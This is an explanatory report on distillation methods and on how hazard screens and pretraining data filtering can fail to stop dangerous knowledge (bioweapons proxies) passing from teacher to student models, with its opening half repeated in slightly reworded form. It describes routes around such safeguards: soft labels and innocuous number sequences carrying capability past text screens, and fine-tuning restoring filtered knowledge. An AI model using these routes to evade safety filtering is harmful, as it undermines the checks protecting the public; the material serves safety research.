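# Screening Teacher-Generated Text and Soft-Label Distillation: How Hazardous Knowledge Can Pass from Teacher to Student Models

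## What are the ways to distil a model, and where can a hazard screen sit?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, and a year later Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush adapted it to models that write whole sentences. Distillation is now an ordinary step in building language models.

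According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories do at least basic filtering of their training data as part of their safety work. This report is about filtering out hazardous knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon. A hazard screen is a classifier or rule that removes text it flags as hazardous before a model trains on it.

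O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a screen and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the text that passed it. The strictest version used a keyword blocklist that removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the last phase of training, a less strict version sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored some of them. The resulting models did poorly on harmless exam questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and they resisted relearning that knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of related biology text.

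The developer of such a model may want to make it more capable by distilling it from a larger teacher trained on unfiltered data. Because that data includes the documents the developer removed, some of their content may come back through the teacher. Whether a screen can catch it depends on what the teacher supplies. The same classifier can read any text the teacher writes. But if the teacher supplies probabilities, the student trains on thousands of numbers per word, nearly all of them for words that do not appear in the text the classifier reads.

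Distillation doesn't transfer everything a teacher has learned, though. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned both English and Korean, suppressed its Korean by unlearning (further training meant to remove a capability), and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. The student learned English, but when the researchers fine-tuned it on Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the suppressed teacher did. What transfers depends on what the teacher's outputs express, so the details of each distillation mode matter.

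### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the text that precedes the token it is predicting), the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/T)}$$

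Here $c$ is the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Ordinary next-token training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in a real text. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

In this example, the vocabulary has five words and the prefix is "The capital of Australia is". The student trained on data filtered to remove every statement that the capital is Canberra, so the missing fact represents a hazardous one.

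| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| purple | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing its order. "Purple" rises from about 1% to 6%, so it counts for more in any loss that uses these probabilities. A real model has a far longer column. The vocabulary described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 262,000 entries.

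### Text distillation

The simplest mode needs none of these numbers. The teacher writes a response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the student trains on the response as if it were any other text. Writing $q$ for the student's probabilities, and $c_t$ for the prompt plus the response up to token $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid c_t), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$$

In the example the teacher writes "Canberra" about 64 times in 100, and each time the student's loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$, which pushes it strongly towards that word. But each training sample contains only one word, and the screen can read it. This mode is also called sequence-level or hard distillation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) calls it black-box distillation because it relies only on the teacher's outputs. The student's developer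 doesn't need a copy of the teacher. As Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) note in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, large companies sell text distillation as a service.

### Soft labels, and the two directions of KL

A soft label is the whole column: the teacher's probability for every possible next token after a given prefix. In soft-label distillation (also called logit distillation) the student trains to match it. The text that supplies the prefixes can come from anywhere. The teacher may write it, or the developer may take ordinary web pages and have the teacher compute its probabilities at each position, as Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. The usual loss is

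$$L_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_t \sum_{v} p(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c_t)}{q(v \mid c_t)}$$

with both distributions at temperature $T$. The factor $T^2$ makes up for gradients that shrink as the temperature rises. Developers often blend this with the ordinary next-token loss. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, weight the teacher's part by $\alpha$ and the real next token by $1-\alpha$.

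The inner sum is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. It weights each word's log-ratio by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL swaps the roles and weights by the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

On the toy distributions at temperature 1, with natural logarithms, the terms come out like this:

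| Next word | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.22 | −0.07 |
| Sydney | −0.26 | 0.78 |
| Melbourne | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Perth | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| purple | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.86 | 0.93 |

Forward KL is large because the student gives too little probability to Canberra. That error contributes little to reverse KL, which is large because the student gives too much probability to Sydney. The initial gradient on Canberra's logit is about seven times smaller under reverse KL (0.09 against 0.62), which is one reason reverse KL transfers rare behaviour slowly.

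Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the teacher and student distributions are identical, so a student of unlimited capacity would end up matching the teacher with either one, though it might get there differently. Real students can't match the teacher exactly, so the choice affects what they learn. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher distribution that has two humps and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL stretches the student's hump across both of the teacher's, while minimising reverse KL places it over one of them. The survey also gives an identity that explains why much training code contains no visible KL term. The cross-entropy $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$ equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL (in the example, 2.856 = 0.992 + 1.864). The entropy of a fixed teacher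 doesn't depend on the student, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises forward KL.

### Keeping only the top of the list

Storing 262,000 numbers for every position of a training set costs a great deal, so many developers keep only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens. With $S_K$ for that set,

$$L_{K} = \sum_t \sum_{v \in S_K} p(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c_t)}{q(v \mid c_t)}$$

Top-K soft-label distillation keeps only the teacher's K most probable tokens, so the developer must decide what to do with the remaining probability. The developer can drop it, rescale the kept values so that they add up to one, or pool it into a single leftover category. With $K=2$ in the example, rescaling raises Canberra from 0.64 to 0.74 and Sydney from 0.23 to 0.26, while the other two options leave both values unchanged.

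*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a $K$ of 1,000 tokens, while *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used 32. At $K=1$, this mode is close to text distillation, because the student trains on a single token per position, weighted by the teacher's confidence in it. But even a small $K$ above 1 adds tokens that the text doesn't contain.

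### When the student writes

In the modes so far the student trains on somebody else's prefixes. In use it has to continue its own, mistakes included, and a teacher's model solution is little help to a student that went wrong at line three. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a standard form, the average reverse KL over the $N$ tokens that the student wrote:

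$$L_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c_t)\big), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

The teacher still computes a full distribution at every position. A variant that uses fewer computing resources scores only the token the student chose, with $\log p(y_t \mid c_t) - \log q(y_t \mid c_t)$ as the reward. If the student writes "Sydney", the reward is $\ln(0.23/0.70) = -1.11$, and the update makes Sydney less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it. Song and Zheng make this point in general terms. It matters a good deal for leakage (what a student gains from a teacher that has the knowledge, beyond what a matched control student gains from one that lacks it). With full-vocabulary scoring, the student immediately gets the signal that the answer is Canberra, while with single-token scoring it has to sample Canberra by chance first.

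Who writes the text and which divergence the loss uses are separate choices. Reverse KL is common in on-policy work, but Tang and colleagues also ran top-K forward KL on student-written text. A student can also have several teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using on-policy distillation to merge a capability teacher and a safety teacher into one model.

### Hidden states

The last mode goes below the output. A language model turns each prefix into a series of internal activation vectors, one per layer, before it computes any logits. Hidden-state distillation (or feature distillation) trains the student to reproduce some of these. A basic loss is

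$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \sum_t \big\lVert W h_S(c_t) - h_T(c_t) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the activations of teacher and student at chosen layers, and $W$ is a learned matrix that reconciles their sizes. Variants match other internals. MiniLM, a compression method that *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites, distils the teacher's self-attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another. All of this requires access to the inside of the teacher, so it is mostly open to developers who own the teacher or can download its weights.

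### Where a screen can act

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) defines a text screen as a function $F(x, y)$ that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for the pairs to keep. Because both inputs are text, the function can't screen the non-text data that the student also trains on in most modes of distillation.

| Mode | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | What a text screen can read | What it cannot read |
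|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Teacher | The text itself | Prompt, teacher text | Nothing, though it may misjudge what it reads |
| Soft-label | Teacher or existing corpus | Probabilities for all tokens | Prompt, text | Probabilities of unwritten words |
| Top-K soft-label | Teacher or existing corpus | Probabilities for K tokens | Prompt, text | Probabilities of unwritten words among the K |
| On-policy | Student | Scores for the student's tokens | Prompt, student text | The teacher's entire contribution |
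| Hidden-state | Teacher or existing corpus | Activation vectors | Prompt, text | The activations |

Developers can screen prompts in every mode of distillation, and doing so takes few resources. For example, they can leave out questions about virology. But this screening happens before the teacher produces any output, so it can miss hazardous responses to harmless prompts.

In text distillation the student trains only on the teacher's text, so that text is the natural place for a screen. Screening all of it still doesn't guarantee catching everything that passes to the student. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a small student on those. The student scored 56.3% on the test questions, against 47.4% for a control student whose teacher had not trained on the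 benchmark. No content classifier would flag a list of numbers. This was one training run on school science, so I would conclude only that text that looks clean can still pass something on to the student.

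## What are the ways to distil a model, and where can a hazard screen sit?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, and a year later Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush adapted it to models that write whole sentences. It is now an ordinary step in building language models.

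Most frontier laboratories also do at least basic filtering of their training data as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The filtering discussed here targets hazardous knowledge, which is technical knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon. A hazard screen is a classifier or rule that removes text it flags as hazardous before a model trains on it.

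In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a screen and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the text that passed it. The strictest version used a keyword blocklist to remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last phase of training and restored some of them. The resulting models did poorly on harmless exam questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and they resisted relearning that knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of related biology text.

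The developer of such a model may want to make it more capable by distilling it from a larger teacher that trained on the documents the developer removed. The student may then learn some of their content from the teacher, and whether a screen can catch it depends on what the teacher supplies. The classifier that screened the documents can also screen text the teacher writes. But if the teacher supplies probabilities, the student trains on thousands of numbers per word, nearly all of them for words that don't appear in the text.

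Distillation doesn't transfer everything a teacher contains. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned both English and Korean, suppressed its Korean by unlearning (further training meant to remove a capability), and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. The student learned English, but when both models were fine-tuned on Korean, it learned the language much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. What a student learns from distillation depends on what the teacher's outputs express, so the details of each mode matter.

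### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the text that precedes the token it is predicting), the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/T)}$$

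Here $c$ is the prefix, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Ordinary next-token training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a real text. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

This example uses a vocabulary of five words and the prefix "The capital of Australia is". The student trained on data with every statement that the capital is Canberra removed, so the missing fact represents a hazardous one. The probabilities are rounded.

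| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| purple | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing the order of its entries. "Purple" goes from about 1% to 6%, so it counts for more in any loss that uses these probabilities. A real model's column is far longer. Gemma 4, a family of openly downloadable models, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

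### Text distillation

The simplest mode needs none of these numbers. The teacher writes a response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and the student trains on the response as if it were any other text. Writing $q$ for the student's probabilities, and $c_t$ for the prompt plus the response up to but not including token $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid c_t), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$$

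In the example the teacher writes "Canberra" about 64 times in 100, and each time the student's loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$, which pushes it strongly toward that word. But each training sample contains only one word, which the screen can read. This mode is also called sequence-level or hard distillation. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) calls it black-box distillation because it relies only on the teacher's outputs. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) notes that major companies offer text distillation as a service, so the student's developer doesn't need a copy of the teacher.

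### Soft labels, and the two directions of KL

A soft label is the whole column: the teacher's probability for every possible next token after a given prefix. In soft-label distillation (also called logit distillation) the student trains to match it. The text that supplies the prefixes can come from anywhere. The teacher may write it, or the developer may take ordinary web pages and have the teacher compute its probabilities at each position, as Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. The usual loss is

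$$L_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_t \sum_{v} p(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c_t)}{q(v \mid c_t)}$$

with both distributions at temperature $T$. The factor $T^2$ makes up for gradients that shrink as the temperature rises. Developers often blend this with the ordinary next-token loss. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, weight the teacher's part by $\alpha$ and the real next token by $1-\alpha$.

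The inner sum is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. It weights each word's log-ratio by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL swaps the roles and weights by the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

On the toy distributions at temperature 1, with natural logarithms, the terms come out like this:

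| Next word | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.22 | −0.07 |
| Sydney | −0.26 | 0.78 |
| Melbourne | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Perth | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| purple | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.86 | 0.93 |

Forward KL is large because the student gives Canberra too little probability, whereas reverse KL is large because the student gives Sydney too much. Canberra's low probability has little effect on reverse KL. The initial gradient on Canberra's logit is about seven times smaller under reverse KL (0.09 against 0.62), which is one reason reverse KL transfers rare behaviour slowly.

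Both measures reach zero only when the distributions are identical, so for a student of unlimited capacity the choice would affect only the path of training, not the final result. Real students can't match the teacher exactly, so the two directions lead to different final distributions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher distribution that has two humps and a student that can form only one. Forward KL stretches the student's hump across both, and reverse KL places it on one of them. The survey also shows that the cross-entropy $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$ equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. In the example, 2.856 = 0.992 + 1.864. The entropy of a fixed teacher doesn't depend on the student, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the forward KL, which is why much training code contains no visible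 KL term.

### Keeping only the top of the list

Storing 262,000 numbers for every position of a training set costs a great deal, so some developers keep only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens. With $S_K$ for that set,

$$L_{K} = \sum_t \sum_{v \in S_K} p(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c_t)}{q(v \mid c_t)}$$

In top-K soft-label distillation, the developer must also decide whether to drop the probability outside the top K tokens, rescale the kept values so that they add up to one, or pool the remainder into a single leftover category. With $K=2$ in the example, Canberra and Sydney stay at 0.64 and 0.23 without rescaling, or become 0.74 and 0.26 with it.

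$K$ varies widely between papers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,000 tokens per position, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) kept 32. At $K=1$ this mode is nearly the same as text distillation, because the student trains on a single token per position, weighted by the teacher's probability for it. With any larger $K$, the student also trains on tokens that the text doesn't contain.

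### When the student writes

In the modes so far the student trains on somebody else's prefixes. In use it has to continue its own, mistakes included, and a teacher's model solution is little help to a student that went wrong at line three. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use the average reverse KL over the $N$ tokens that the student wrote:

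$$L_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c_t)\big), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here the teacher still computes a full distribution at every position. A variant that needs less computation looks only at the token the student chose and uses $\log p(y_t \mid c_t) - \log q(y_t \mid c_t)$ as a reward. If the student writes "Sydney", the reward is $\ln(0.23/0.70) = -1.11$, and the update makes "Sydney" less likely without indicating which token should replace it. Song and Zheng make this point in general terms. It bears on leakage, which is what a student gains from a teacher that has the knowledge, beyond what a matched control student gains from a teacher that lacks it. Full-vocabulary scoring directly raises the probability of "Canberra" at the first attempt, if only slightly, while single-token scoring can't reward the word until the student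 happens to sample it.

The source of the training text and the divergence used in the loss are separate choices. Reverse KL is common in on-policy work, but Tang and colleagues also ran top-K forward KL on student-written text. A student can also have several teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using on-policy distillation to merge a capability teacher and a safety teacher into one model.

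### Hidden states

A language model turns each prefix into a series of internal activation vectors, layer by layer, before it computes any logits. Hidden-state distillation (or feature distillation) trains the student to reproduce some of these. The text can again come from the teacher or from an existing corpus. A basic loss is

$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \sum_t \big\lVert W h_S(c_t) - h_T(c_t) \big\rVert^2$$

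where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the activations of teacher and student at chosen layers, and $W$ is a learned matrix that reconciles their sizes. Variants match other internals. MiniLM, a compression method that *Let the Data Decide* (2026) cites, distils the teacher's self-attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another. All of this requires access to the inside of the teacher, so it is mostly open to developers who own the teacher or can download its weights.

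### Where a screen can act

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) defines a text screen as a function $F(x, y)$ that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for the pairs to keep. Both inputs are text, but in most modes of distillation the student also trains on something other than text, which this function does not check.

| Mode | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | What a text screen can read | What it cannot read |
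|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Teacher | The text itself | Prompt, teacher text | Nothing, though it can misclassify |
| Soft-label | Teacher or existing corpus | Probabilities for all tokens | Prompt, text | Probabilities of unwritten words |
| Top-K soft-label | Teacher or existing corpus | Probabilities for K tokens | Prompt, text | Probabilities of unwritten words among the K |
| On-policy | Student | Scores for the student's tokens | Prompt, student text | The teacher's entire contribution |
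| Hidden-state | Teacher or existing corpus | Activation vectors | Prompt, text | The activations |

Screening prompts is easy and possible in every mode of distillation. For example, a developer can choose not to ask the teacher about virology. But this screen is applied before the teacher has contributed anything, so it can miss hazardous responses to harmless prompts.

In text distillation the teacher supplies only text, so that text is the natural place for a screen. However, checking all of it does not guarantee catching everything that passes to the student. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, had it write only number sequences, and trained a small student on those. No content classifier would flag such text, yet the student scored 56.3% on the test questions, against 47.4% for a control student whose teacher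 had not trained on the benchmark. The result comes from one small student, probably trained once, and concerns school science, so it shows that clean-looking text can carry something from the teacher's training but gives little indication of how much.

In on-policy training, a text screen checks text written by the student, which lacks the hazardous knowledge, so the screen will usually find nothing hazardous. Tang and colleagues screened both the prompts and the student's continuations for the name of an animal and for associated words. The student still acquired the teacher's preference for that animal, because the teacher's probabilities conveyed it.

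A developer can also screen the soft labels. Dubiński and colleagues checked the teacher's top 32 tokens at each position, masked any that their text filter would have removed, and rescaled the rest. The mask works one token at a time, so it can easily hide a one-word fact such as "Canberra". Dangerous instructions are harder to mask because they consist largely of ordinary tokens, such as quantities, units, verbs and the names of common equipment. Activations are harder still to screen because they have no tokens to mask.

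The last place to screen is the finished student, which a developer can test whatever the mode of distillation. Tests miss hazards that their questions don't cover, and they can miss suppressed capabilities. Lee and colleagues took a model that had an unwanted capability and trained it until its outputs matched, almost perfectly, those of a model that never had it. A little fine-tuning quickly restored the capability. A serious check therefore includes a relearning test, which fine-tunes the student on the removed material and measures how quickly the capability returns. Even then, the developer gets a bad result only after paying for the training, and the result doesn't identify the samples responsible.

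### Facts, skills and dispositions

Facts, skills and dispositions can all pass from teacher to student, and experiments on one are weak evidence about the others. A fact is a particular piece of content, such as the name of a capital or the temperature of a reaction. A skill is the ability to get new cases right, such as in long division or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way, such as liking bears or refusing certain requests. Hazardous knowledge consists of facts and skills. Dispositions affect whether a model will share that knowledge, which is a separate problem.

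O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line between knowledge and propensities to explain why filtering worked so well on biology when other groups had found it unreliable against toxic language. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes it, while a propensity can emerge without precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, the results of many distillation experiments may not apply to hazardous knowledge, because they implant dispositions, which are easy to implant and measure. A fondness for bears is a single bias that can shift thousands of predictions slightly in one direction, whereas a synthesis route is a long run of specific tokens that must each be right. Distillation that transmits the bias may therefore carry far too little information to transmit the route.

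The evidence on how well soft labels teach facts is mixed. He et al. distilled into a student that had already trained on four trillion tokens. Compared with ordinary next-token training on the same text, soft labels improved the student's reasoning but slowed its uptake of facts. Where the teacher was least certain, soft labels pushed the student toward the correct token about half as strongly as the real text would have. But the baseline trained on text that states the facts. A student with filtered data has no such text, so even this weaker push is more than it would otherwise get.

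Exact wording seems to pass poorly from teacher to student, though someone trying to make a weapon doesn't need it. Borkar and colleagues counted 1,955 passages that their teacher could reproduce word for word but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size could not. The student trained on soft labels could reproduce 18 of them.

Dubiński and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether skills transfer. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task it could not have learned from web pages, and then distilled it on unrelated text with digits and task words filtered out. A student trained on the masked soft labels explained 38% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the sampled text alone explained none. But when the skill was counting letters, which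 the student could already do a little, teacher text alone raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In both experiments, the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, which would not be true of a student pretrained separately on filtered data.

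## How well does hazard screening work on text?

Hazard screens have the best record on human-written text. Filtering can effectively limit some unwanted capabilities, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Bioweapons knowledge is easier to filter because it belongs to a field with its own vocabulary and literature. Cybersecurity is harder because offensive hacking skills overlap heavily with defensive ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether filtering can limit the offensive skills as an open question.

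### A blocklist, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to screen, so their pipeline starts with a keyword search, which takes little compute. They built the keyword list from 15,231 research papers that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, and the search flags any document that contains two or more.

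On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the proxy documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxies (its precision). Terms such as "firefly luciferase" and "memory B cells" also appear in a lot of ordinary biology.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits each flagged document into chunks and estimates the probability that each one contains proxy knowledge. If the estimate for any chunk exceeds 0.0105, or about 1%, the filter removes the whole document. This threshold removed about 5% of the documents intended for the final phase of training, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Building both stages and running them over the entire corpus took less than 1% as much computation as training.

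### What the filtered models still knew

The test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of dual-use biology. A model can score 46% on it without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together, and counts the option it gives the highest probability after the question as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

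| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU, a general exam benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

On the second version, the filtered models score close to chance and lose little general knowledge. Their multiple-choice scores stay about ten points above chance, perhaps because the models can still use cues in the options. But the unfiltered model was weak, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full benchmark. Filtering could therefore remove only 11 to 18 points of knowledge, much less than a frontier model would have.

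The fine-tuning attack made two passes over the 24,453 papers in the full proxy collection, or 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Getting that data is easier in distillation, because a teacher with the knowledge can write it.

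Other measurements suggest that filtering is much less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After only 100,000 tokens, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about three thousand times as many, 300 million, in their attack. The two results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi measured average prediction loss, which a model can lower by picking up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers without learning many specific facts. Their unfiltered model was also small, which made it easier to match. Still, the 300 million figure can't be assumed to hold for filtered models in general. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning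 could reverse filtering in models of protein sequences with relatively few resources.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions that another model had written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no defence the researchers tried worked when fine-tuning was combined with a supplied abstract.

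### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Useful and unwanted material often appear in the same document, which a document filter must keep or discard whole. Language models can also learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology.

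Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, so the researchers started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features that tend to respond to particular topics. One language model described each feature, and another picked out 600 as medical. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above average). The label then spread to adjacent tokens that drew any response, so it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

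Running the autoencoder over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs much less compute. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. During training, the student either gets no learning signal from the flagged tokens (masking) or receives a placeholder instead of them (removal).

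In one study's corpus, only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore removed as much non-medical text as medical text, and it missed the medical tokens in the other 82% of documents. Across models trained at a range of filtering thresholds, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology ability than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

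Token removal's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers trained, an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the token-removal model's computation to predict medical text equally well, compared with about one thirtieth of the document-filtered model's. Undoing token removal also took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi compared the two methods at one billion parameters and found a factor of about two, so the existence of the advantage seems more certain than its size.

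Rathi and Radford tested how much labeling errors matter by flipping some labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors did less additional harm. Lowering the threshold, so that the classifier removes more of everything, made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough to learn the wanted material from what remained. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered tokens only slightly worse. This could help in biosecurity, where experts could label documents but hardly every word. But the classifier flags tokens by topic, so it may miss text that teaches a capability without looking related to it. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that slip through.

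### Rare hazards and the choice of threshold

How many samples slip through depends heavily on how rare the hazards are. Suppose a teacher writes 10 million samples and 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, which makes 1,000 hazardous samples. The screen has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly removes 1% of harmless samples. With $N$ samples, a hazardous share $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

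$$\text{missed} = N\pi(1-r) = 50, \qquad \text{wrongly discarded} = N(1-\pi)f \approx 100{,}000$$

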